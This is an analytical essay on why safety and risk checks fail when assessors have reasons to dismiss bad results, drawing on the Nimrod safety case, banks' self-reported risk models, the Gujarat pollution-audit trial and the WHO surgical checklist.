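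In April 2010, before leaving a well in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig tested whether the cement was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, where a rise would mean that the cement had not sealed the well. The pressure rose, but the crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which fluid outside was squeezing the pipe, and accepted the result of a different test. The well blew out, and 11 people died. A sound test is therefore not enough if the people running it can always find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

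The paper lists seven conditions that make this more likely. Several were present in the Nimrod project, including a strong prior belief in safety, a shift in purpose from safety to compliance, and a gap between the analysts and the people who operate the equipment. Another condition is that finding a problem would be expensive or embarrassing, which is common when engineers write a safety case for equipment already in service.

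The accounting scholar Michael Power had described a similar pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997), about the spread of auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Power argued that auditors can rarely inspect the work itself, so they check an organisation's system of controls, which leaves records they can examine. Staff learn to produce those records. The audits, which Power called "rituals of verification", reassure outsiders whether or not the work is good, and when something goes wrong the usual response is to demand more of them.

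Evidence from Britain's railways fits his account. After the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that safety auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case was adequate.

Rae and Alexander chose four well-documented accidents that already featured mistaken beliefs, and they accepted the investigators' explanations of the causes. They present their seven conditions as hypotheses, and note that the same conditions exist in many organisations that have had no accident. An activity that changed nobody's mind was not necessarily blind, because a good inspection of a safe aircraft may change nobody's mind either. It is more useful to ask beforehand what result would make managers stop, and whether the activity could produce it.

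### Keeping the safety case

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly, but make them much shorter. He wanted a single "risk case" for each type of aircraft, written in-house in plain language, with major input from the people who fly and maintain it. The new name was meant to stop authors from assuming at the outset that the aircraft was safe. He also endorsed a suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe".

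Bringing the work in-house would have helped with some of the Nimrod's problems, because ground crew at Kinloss knew the aircraft far better than a consultant in an office. But the ministry's own project team gave H73 its fatal grade, so moving the work in-house alone would not have been enough. Haddon-Cave also recommended an independent military airworthiness authority, and the ministry set one up. A later UK military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the structure of claims, arguments and evidence and uses the Nimrod case to illustrate common pitfalls. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists the review's criticisms in its guide for inspectors.

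In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson defends safety cases against a critical article by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wilkinson argues that she gives too much weight to the Nimrod and that published data, for example from the North Sea, do not support her criticism of offshore safety cases.

The North Sea record is hard to interpret, though. Britain introduced offshore safety cases after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. Around the same time, it moved offshore regulation to a different agency, and operators had just seen how much harm a disaster could do them. Any of these changes could explain a later fall in accidents. Evidence from the railways supports both sides. A senior rail inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective",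 while executives said their employees' contributions had been surprisingly valuable.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Sujan (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and suggested that hospitals should use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. This is a judgement about how best to use safety cases and doesn't measure their effect. In *Safety Cases*, Habli was still asking which research methods could show whether safety cases work. Major accidents are so rare that even a large benefit could take decades to appear in the figures.

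Rae and Alexander propose a more practical measure. They suggest studying organisations that have not had an accident and counting how often a safety activity leads to a significant change in design or operations. A count near zero over many projects would be a strong sign that the activity had become a formality, though a high count would not prove that the changes prevented accidents.

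## Banks that measure their own risk

Aircraft accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases work, but researchers can check many of a bank's risk estimates within a year. Large banks use their own models to judge how risky their loans and trades are, and regulators use the results to decide how much of each bank's funding must come from shareholders. A lower estimate saves the bank money immediately, which gives its staff a motive to skew the models' inputs. Researchers can later count how many borrowers defaulted and how often trades lost more than the bank had predicted. They can also compare the estimates of several banks that assessed the same borrower.

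### How an estimate becomes a cost

A bank lends mostly borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. The rest is its capital, which belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank that has lent €100, of which €8 is capital, can lose €8 before depositors and other creditors are at risk. Shareholders often prefer to have less at stake, especially if they expect the government to rescue a failing bank, so regulators set a minimum level of capital.

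The minimum depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets. The bank calculates these by multiplying each loan or other asset by a percentage that reflects its risk and adding up the results. In 1988 the Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors from many countries agree common standards, fixed the percentages itself. A loan to a company had a weight of 100 per cent whether the company was thriving or struggling. The minimum was 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, so a €100 loan to a company needed €8 of capital. Critics objected that this encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, which would pay more interest while the bank's capital requirement stayed the same.

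The committee's second set of rules, Basel II, let banks use their own models if supervisors approved them. The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within the next year, which a formula converts into a risk weight. If the weight is 50 per cent, the €100 loan needs only €4 of capital. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering a very low estimate by a small amount saves more capital than lowering a high one by the same amount.

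Banks estimate the value at risk from their trading, which is the loss they expect to exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $50 million at the 99 per cent level, it should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not show how large the loss might be on that day. Regulators set the capital a bank must hold for trading by scaling the figure up to cover ten days and multiplying it by at least three.

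### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, and 45 of the 1,603 banks studied in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) chose to use their own models. They had to move their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the model for each, and typically had five years to finish. During the transition, a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others, although it reported default estimates for both.

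Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million to compare pairs of these banks that lent to the same firm between 2008 and 2012. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the firm would default within a year, which should not depend on the terms of either loan, but only one had to hold more capital if its estimate was high. Estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected the bank's capital. For a typical borrower, correcting the difference would raise the capital required for a €100 unsecured loan from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

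The lower estimates were also wrong. In every year of the study, borrowers whose estimates counted towards capital defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. The 2008 recession could have caught any bank by surprise, but the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The errors were largest among the supposedly safest borrowers, where a low estimate saves the most capital:

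| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 using the estimate | Capital per €100 using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The capital figures are for the unsecured part of each loan. Using actual default rates across all these loans would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. The safest group accounted for €24.4 billion of the increase.

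Lending staff seem to have known more about the risk of loans than the banks' estimates showed. The average interest rate was 8.8 per cent on loans whose risk estimates affected capital requirements and 7.9 per cent on the others, although the first group had lower estimated risk. The researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment records, which was possible for only a small share of the loans, but the difference remained when they compared loans to the same firm. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risk estimates for the same borrower.

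When a portfolio moved to the new rules, the estimates for its existing loans did not change noticeably, and a sudden drop would have attracted the supervisors' attention. But for loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates fell short of actual defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks took less account of unfavourable "soft" information, which did not require them to falsify anything. A loan officer who hears that a firm's best manager is about to leave, for example, can omit this from the assessment.

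Some of the gap may arise innocently, because the most optimistic bank tends to win the business. If two honest banks put a borrower's chance of default at 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, the first will probably offer the cheaper loan, and only its estimate will enter the register. But a bank that believed its low estimates would have little reason to charge these borrowers more interest.

Supervisors had approved all of these models. They had hundreds to examine and looked at them one at a time, so they had less data for spotting bias than the researchers did. They also did not see the interest rates. An approved model can therefore be sound when the supervisor tests it and become less accurate once staff have a reason to feed it favourable information.

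### Fifteen banks and the same borrowers

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and since 2009 supervisors have collected the risk estimates of the biggest banks in each group. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these records to compare 15 banks on loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far a bank's default estimate was from the median estimate of the banks that shared the loan.

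One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median, while another's averaged 69 per cent above it. Banks closer to their regulatory limits tended to give lower estimates. On average, estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point by which a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was lower. That is a tenth of the median estimate, which was 0.7 per cent. Across whole portfolios, the estimates of banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by up to one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

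A low risk estimate raises a bank's capital ratio, which would make it harder to find that banks with less capital give lower estimates. The pattern also remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself as its capital rose and fell. This weakens a better objection, that some banks may hold less capital and give lower estimates because they sincerely worry less about risk, since a bank's general attitude to risk should not change much from one quarter to the next. The pattern was stronger for privately owned borrowers, about which there is less public information and bankers have more room for judgement.

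The researchers then looked at how banks priced their loans. Default estimates from banks with little capital predicted the interest they charged less well, which suggests that the staff setting the price used information missing from the official estimate. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), draws the same conclusion.

The study measures disagreement between banks, so it cannot show which of them was right about a borrower. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period and did not yet use these estimates to set their capital. Their immediate motive was weaker, although they could benefit later from getting favourable models approved. The German study addresses the first limitation by comparing estimates with actual defaults.

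### When trading losses exceed the forecast

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied trading at 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They counted "exceptions", the days on which a bank lost more than its reported value at risk. A bank that takes big risks should report a big value at risk, so it should have no more exceptions than a cautious bank. At the 99 per cent level, both should have about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days.

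Banks overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis, when accurate figures mattered most. The average was 0.09 per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The overall average of 0.54 looks like honest reporting only because it combines these periods.

Most of that rise could have come from market moves that no bank expected. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks with one another in the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that such a bank underreported its risk by about 20 per cent. The average capital charge for trading at these banks was about $1.7 billion in 2008, and a fifth of that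 is over $300 million.

Perhaps the banks that lost the most capital in the crisis also had the worst models. To test this, the researchers used the threshold at which penalties begin. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in a "green" zone and faces no penalty. A fifth exception moves it into a "yellow" zone, where its capital requirement rises and supervisors examine its model more closely. Basel guidance also puts the burden of proof on the bank.

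A bank just below the threshold has more to lose from another exception than a bank already above it, so it has a strong reason to report cautiously. The researchers sorted banks by their exceptions over the previous three quarters. Those heading for the yellow zone had an average of 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those likely to stay in the green zone. Among banks nearer the threshold, the difference was still fivefold. This supports the main finding but isn't conclusive, because only 24 of the observations were in the yellow group and a bank with several recent exceptions may simply have a poor model.

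Banks can reduce the risk they report through technical choices that are each defensible. For example, they choose how many years of price history to use, and a longer history dilutes the effect of a recent crisis. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on such choices and found that banks with little equity capital tended to choose less conservative methods.

Even the count of exceptions can be misleading. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profit figures that included fees and commissions. Suppose a bank with a value at risk of $50 million loses $55 million on its positions but earns $10 million in fees that day. It records a loss of $45 million and no exception, even though its positions lost more than the value at risk. A supervisor who relied on those records could approve a bad model.

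### JPMorgan's risk limits in 2012

Statistics like these show that a bank's risk estimates tend to be lower when it gains from a low estimate, but rarely how anyone decided on the estimate. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by staff from both parties for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives more detail. It reconstructs the trades behind what the press called the London Whale affair. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion betting on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts.

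According to passages quoted by Common Dreams (2013), staff routinely told managers when the portfolio exceeded its risk limits. Managers mostly ignored these breaches or ended them by raising the limit, so they both overruled findings and rewrote the rule.

The office also changed how it measured risk. Traders and analysts complained that its value-at-risk model overstated the danger, and in late January 2012 the office hurriedly adopted a different one while it was over its limit. The complaint may have been sincere and partly right, since a model can be too cautious. But the office settled this technical argument when one of the answers would spare it from cutting its positions. The eventual loss does not by itself show that the new model was wrong, because value at risk covers a single day and the loss built up over months.

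Extracts in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* show that JPMorgan meant its limits as "guidelines and red flags". Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, said a breach was supposed to start a conversation and did not automatically oblige traders to sell. The investigators found few messages or calls in which anyone asked whether the strategy made sense. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that they also criticised the bank's federal regulator for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly.

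### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5 per cent and new ones pay 4 per cent, investors will pay only about 80 cents on the dollar for the old one. The loss does little immediate harm if the bank can wait for repayment, but depositors can withdraw their money at any time.

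To measure this risk, a bank has to assume how long depositors will leave their money. If managers assume depositors will stay longer, the deposits match the bonds better and the calculated risk falls, even though the bank still owns the same bonds. The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its long-term limits for interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank dealt with the breach by making "counterintuitive" assumptions about its deposits, which did not reduce the actual risk. Over the same period it removed hedges, contracts that would have protected it against rising rates.

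This skewed input hid a warning that an otherwise working procedure would have given. It did not cause the losses on the bonds, and an honest calculation might not have saved the bank, since managers had tolerated breaches of the same limits for five years. In the letter accompanying its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement" and a board that failed to hold the managers accountable. It also noted the bank's unusual dependence on large deposits that government insurance did not cover, which their owners had good reason to withdraw quickly.

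The Federal Reserve, one of the bank's supervisors, admitted in its review that its staff had not acted forcefully enough. According to PBS, the review described supervisors as unwilling to be hard on managers even as they saw problems grow, and the bank kept good supervisory ratings. An institution reviewing its own conduct has reason to play down its mistakes, so these admissions are more credible than its criticisms of the bank's managers.

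### Do stronger risk officers help?

Banks also employ people whose job is to resist this kind of pressure, and some give them much more power than others. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large American banking groups. A bank scores higher if, for example, its chief risk officer is a senior executive whose pay is close to the chief executive's, or if the board's risk committee meets often and includes people with banking experience. They collected the data by hand, and an earlier version covers the 74 largest listed groups.

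Banks whose internal checks scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and higher profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. This is some of the better evidence that internal checks can work, because the researchers measured the checks before the crisis and included banks that came through it well.

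One objection is that cautious banks appoint powerful risk officers. If so, a bank that fared well in 2008 might have done just as well with a weak risk officer, because its directors never wanted to take the risks. In the 2010 version, Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference in caution between banks. The result held when they also allowed for the possibility that a bank's past risks had influenced its present controls.

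Neither step fully removes the objection. A board that becomes nervous may promote its risk officer and cut risky lending in the same year, and the promotion would then seem to have caused the cuts. Only a trial that assigned strong risk officers to banks at random could rule this out. Still, the finding is consistent with what happened at JPMorgan, where staff reported the breaches but nobody with the power to stop the trades did so in time.

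### The output floor

Regulators have also tried to limit how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor", which stops a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give.

A bank might have risk-weighted assets of 100 under the standard weights and 50 under its own models. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, it would need capital of 8 under the standard weights but only 4 under its models. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to 72.5, so it needs capital of 5.8, 45 per cent more than under its models alone. If its staff then lower their estimate from 50 to 40, the bank gains nothing, because it still needs capital of 5.8.

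A bank above the floor can still gain by lowering its modelled figure. A cut from 90 to 80 would save 0.8 of capital, just as before. In the German study, the average risk weight was 49 per cent for loans whose estimates affected capital and 61.6 per cent for the others. The first figure is about 80 per cent of the second, so a floor of 72.5 per cent might not have affected the average bank. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different loans and the averages ignore loan size. Because the floor applies to a bank's total, high weights on risky loans can make up for estimates that are far too low on safe ones.

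The floor also affects honest banks. If the true figure in the example is 50, the bank has to hold an extra 1.8 of capital for risks it does not have. Once the floor sets the capital requirement, the bank can replace a safe borrower with a riskier one in the same standard category and earn more interest without holding more capital. This incentive was the main complaint about the 1988 rules.

Behn and colleagues nevertheless support such limits, because simple rules leave banks less discretion. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a skewed estimate, but the bank still makes the estimate. Changing who pays the assessor, by contrast, is meant to improve the estimate itself.

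The European Union has been phasing in the floor since January 2025. It is 55 per cent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. At 55 per cent, the bank in the example needs capital of 4.4, only slightly more than its own models require. Britain plans to introduce its version in January 2027. In the United States, federal agencies proposed changes to banks' capital requirements on 19 March 2026, according to Columbia Law School's blog on corporations and capital markets.

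## Two field tests: pollution auditors in Gujarat and surgical checklists

In 2009 researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. The audit stayed much the same, with the same measurements and standard report. Meanwhile, hospitals in many countries were adopting a short surgical safety checklist, some by choice and others because a health authority required it. In both cases a written procedure stayed nearly constant while the conditions around it varied. The Gujarat study was a randomised trial, so its results are much easier to interpret than those of the checklist studies, which mostly compare patients before and after a hospital adopted the list.

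### Auditors who worked for the factories

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring polluting plants to have outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, helped fund the later field trial. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a yearly report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

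The court included several safeguards. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no audit market where someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, as do many credit rating agencies and AI developers' paid outside evaluators. Boeing's delegated staff were even closer to the company they checked.

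Judging by their prices, some Gujarat auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile mill, the most common type of plant in the study. An auditor who invented favourable readings could charge less than an honest competitor and also please the client. Before the trial, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The board gave the reports little more than a formal review.

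Changing who paid the auditors might not have been enough. Max Bazerman and his colleagues had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. If that was the main problem in Gujarat, new financial terms would have made little difference to auditors used to seeing things the factories' way.

### The trial

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

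- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

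Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system. The auditors had no warning of these checks, and the researchers did not pass the results to the board.

Reports under the old system badly understated pollution. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeat readings. If factories had been aiming for that range to save money on pollution control, the repeat readings would have clustered there too.

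Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, a regulator with only their reports would have been wrong to trust about one in three passes under the old system and about one in twelve under the new one.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. A firm's general honesty or culture cannot explain why it reported differently for two groups of randomly assigned plants. Comparing these firms' reports directly with the repeat readings gives a result in the same direction, but that result is less precise and could be due to chance.

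Money and monitoring therefore changed what auditors reported, whatever sympathy they felt for their clients, but did not end false reporting. Under the new system, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings still fell just inside the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre with which all four researchers are affiliated, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

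The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions, while those slightly over the limit barely changed theirs. The board's penalties probably explain this, since an honest report was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or had the electricity cut off in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent.

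The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very high. The improvement in auditors' honesty is more certain than the size of the fall in pollution.

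The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including extra monitoring and pollution-control equipment, and that the cleaner air and water were worth about $7,300 per plant. They call these figures tentative. The cost estimate leaves out some of what factories spent on reducing pollution, and the benefit estimate may not suit local conditions.

### Which part of the package worked?

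The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and thought some would do little alone. An auditor who received a higher fee without checks could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Repeat checks would be a weaker deterrent if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business.

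The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution in that system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. It had been falling until then, probably because plants were becoming cleaner, so the payments seem to have made auditors more truthful. But nobody randomised the timing, and something else that changed that year may have caused the jump. In the old system, audit firms also became more accurate if one of their readings had recently been repeated, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

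Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but the researchers estimated that taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. Many auditors would have made more money by accepting the higher fee and skipping the measurements.

These distinctions matter because Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, but had to wait for the High Court's approval and introduced the changes only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor regulators can choose. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were still examining the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had taken up only the practical suggestions and kept the rest for later.

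Without repeat checks, the state cannot pay auditors for accuracy or easily tell whether they have gone back to inventing readings. Factories can no longer choose their auditors, but they can still offer bribes to the ones they are assigned. The 80 per cent reduction in the trial is therefore a poor guide to how well the statewide scheme works.

Other states had even less success copying the reform. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on versions of it but kept their existing rules, which as of 2019 only required factories to certify their own compliance. Neither state had Gujarat's network of outside auditors or a court order requiring audits.

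### When random choice did not help

Duflo and her colleagues also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the trial's design, describes a sample of 960 plants, of which 481 were due to get extra visits. The board's own engineers and scientists carried out these inspections, but the researchers required them to choose the plants for the extra visits at random.

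The extra visits roughly doubled the rate of inspection but only slightly increased compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes the weak result to poor targeting. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while the most suspect might receive ten. The extra visits were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators. In simulations based on the trial, inspections targeted by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

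Random assignment worked well for auditors because it stopped factories from choosing lenient ones. Government inspectors did not depend on the factories for their fees, and sending them to random plants wasted their knowledge of likely offenders. Removing discretion helps when people use it to please those they are checking, but it can do harm when they use it to find danger. The inspectors' knowledge was also limited, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

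Better monitoring can also be combined with stronger incentives. In Surat, the board equipped factories with devices that send live readings of particle emissions, then let a randomly chosen half of 344 factories trade permits to pollute. According to J-PAL, the factories in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others. The other factories had the devices too, so the difference came from putting a price on pollution.

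The audit trial shows that changing incentives can make outside assessors much more truthful. But it involved mostly textile plants and lasted only two years. In a longer programme, the people repeating the measurements might start colluding with the auditors. The trial also had two advantages that many safety decisions lack. A second team could measure the same chimney or drain within days, and the regulator was willing to cut off a bad offender's electricity.

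Some of the earlier cases are closer to these conditions than others. A banking supervisor can compare estimates with defaults after a year, and could reward accuracy in a similar way. Before the Challenger launch, nobody could measure whether the O-rings would seal the next morning. An independent engineer could have repeated the laboratory tests, but someone would still have had to judge what the results meant for the flight. Random assignment may also be a poor fit for specialised work, because an assessor can need months to understand a complicated aircraft or a bank's accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases.

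### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the operating team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and know of any allergies. The list is meant to remind staff of things they might forget and to make them talk to one another, as *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* explains.

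A study of eight hospitals around the world, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009, made the checklist famous. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths and complications both fell, with deaths dropping from 1.5 per cent of patients to 0.8 per cent. Health authorities quickly made checklists compulsory, including in Canada and in England and Wales, where the agency responsible for patient safety required the National Health Service to use the checklist in January 2009.

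In 2014 David Urbach and his colleagues reported no significant fall in deaths or complications at 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted checklists under such a mandate. These hospitals had the same kind of list as the eight in the earlier study, so researchers have looked to differences in measurement, patients and staff behaviour for an explanation.

### Weak comparisons

The eight-hospital study compared patients treated before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist. The hospitals may have been improving for other reasons, or staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The study had no comparison group of similar hospitals that did not adopt the checklist, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in deaths was due to the checklist. The Ontario study also compared periods before and after adoption, so an unrelated change for the worse could in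 principle have hidden a benefit.

Later studies were inconclusive. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study in which the death rate after orthopaedic surgery fell from 1.9 to 1.6 per cent. That study covered only 965 operations, which means fewer than 20 deaths, so even a large benefit could have looked like chance.

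An American study in the same review covered 6,935 operations and found almost no change in deaths, which went from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, a statistically significant improvement. But the researchers reported infections for seven specialties, and the rate rose in four of them, though not significantly. If a checklist had no effect, seven independent comparisons would still have about a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. The hospital staff had also received team training and coaching, so the study did not test the checklist alone.

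Scotland provides a better comparison. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues, who examined more than five million hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. The death rate among surgical patients had been falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before Scottish hospitals introduced the checklist. It fell by 0.069 points a year during the introduction and 0.019 points a year afterwards. The researchers associated the checklist with a 36.6 per cent relative reduction in deaths, and patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement.

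That comparison makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and other parts of it may also have helped surgical patients. The Gujarat experiment also combined several changes, but it assigned them at random, and the Scottish programme did not.

### Low risk to begin with

The checklist may have had less to improve in Ontario, since a hospital that already gives antibiotics on time and checks patients' identities gains little from a reminder. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*, a study of a Chilean teaching hospital, suggests that checklists may reveal institutions whose care has not yet reached a high standard.

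A low death rate alone would not have hidden a benefit as large as the one in 2009. If 7 in every 1,000 patients had died before the mandate, and each of the 101 hospitals had performed only 500 operations in each period, there would have been about 354 deaths in the first period. Halving the risk would have left about 177 in the second, a difference that chance would almost never obscure. A more plausible version of the argument is that most deaths in a good hospital are ones no checklist could prevent, such as those of patients who were already gravely ill.

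The Chilean results do not fit this pattern well. The hospital described its care as comparable to that of similar centres in developed countries, yet patients' odds of dying were almost 30 per cent lower after it introduced the checklist. Deaths also fell sharply in Scotland. Either these hospitals had more room to improve than their reputations suggested, or something other than the starting level of risk explains the results.

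The Chilean hospital's administrators had adopted the checklist voluntarily, without a government mandate. Voluntary adoption may work better because managers who want a checklist are more likely to train people to use it. But those managers may also be making other improvements at the time, as may banks that appoint strong risk officers.

### Ticking the boxes

The remaining explanation is that some hospitals adopted the form without changing how their teams worked. A nurse can tick all 19 items while the surgeon is still scrubbing and the anaesthetist is on the telephone. The hospital can then report full compliance even though the team has shared no useful information.

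Observers have found that staff often do not complete the checks properly. In 2010 the Colorado Hospital Association, the state medical society and the main liability insurer for Colorado's doctors and hospitals jointly produced a standard version of the checklist. Despite this professional support and the insurer's interest in fewer claims, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that compliance in observed operations was poor and varied between surgical specialties. The variation could reflect each specialty's habits, though some items may also be less relevant to certain operations.

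According to *Healthcare Priorities for Surgical Care in Canada*, a ten-year review of Canadian medicolegal cases listed poor team coordination on the checklist, departures from hospital procedure, and breakdowns in communication among the main causes of harm to patients. Like accident inquiries, such reviews leave out most cases that ended well.

Box-ticking could explain the Ontario result, but proving it would require observers to record how teams used the list and then compare their patients' outcomes. Researchers have developed a scale for rating how a team behaves during the checks. A stronger test would randomly assign some hospitals to use the checklist alone and others to use it with training in how to speak up, then compare deaths and complications between the two groups.

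The evidence on culture is therefore weaker than the evidence on incentives. The checklist studies show that hospitals can introduce the same procedure with very different results, and the observations in Colorado show that having a standard list does not make staff use it properly. Neither shows that better communication caused the improvements in Scotland or Chile.

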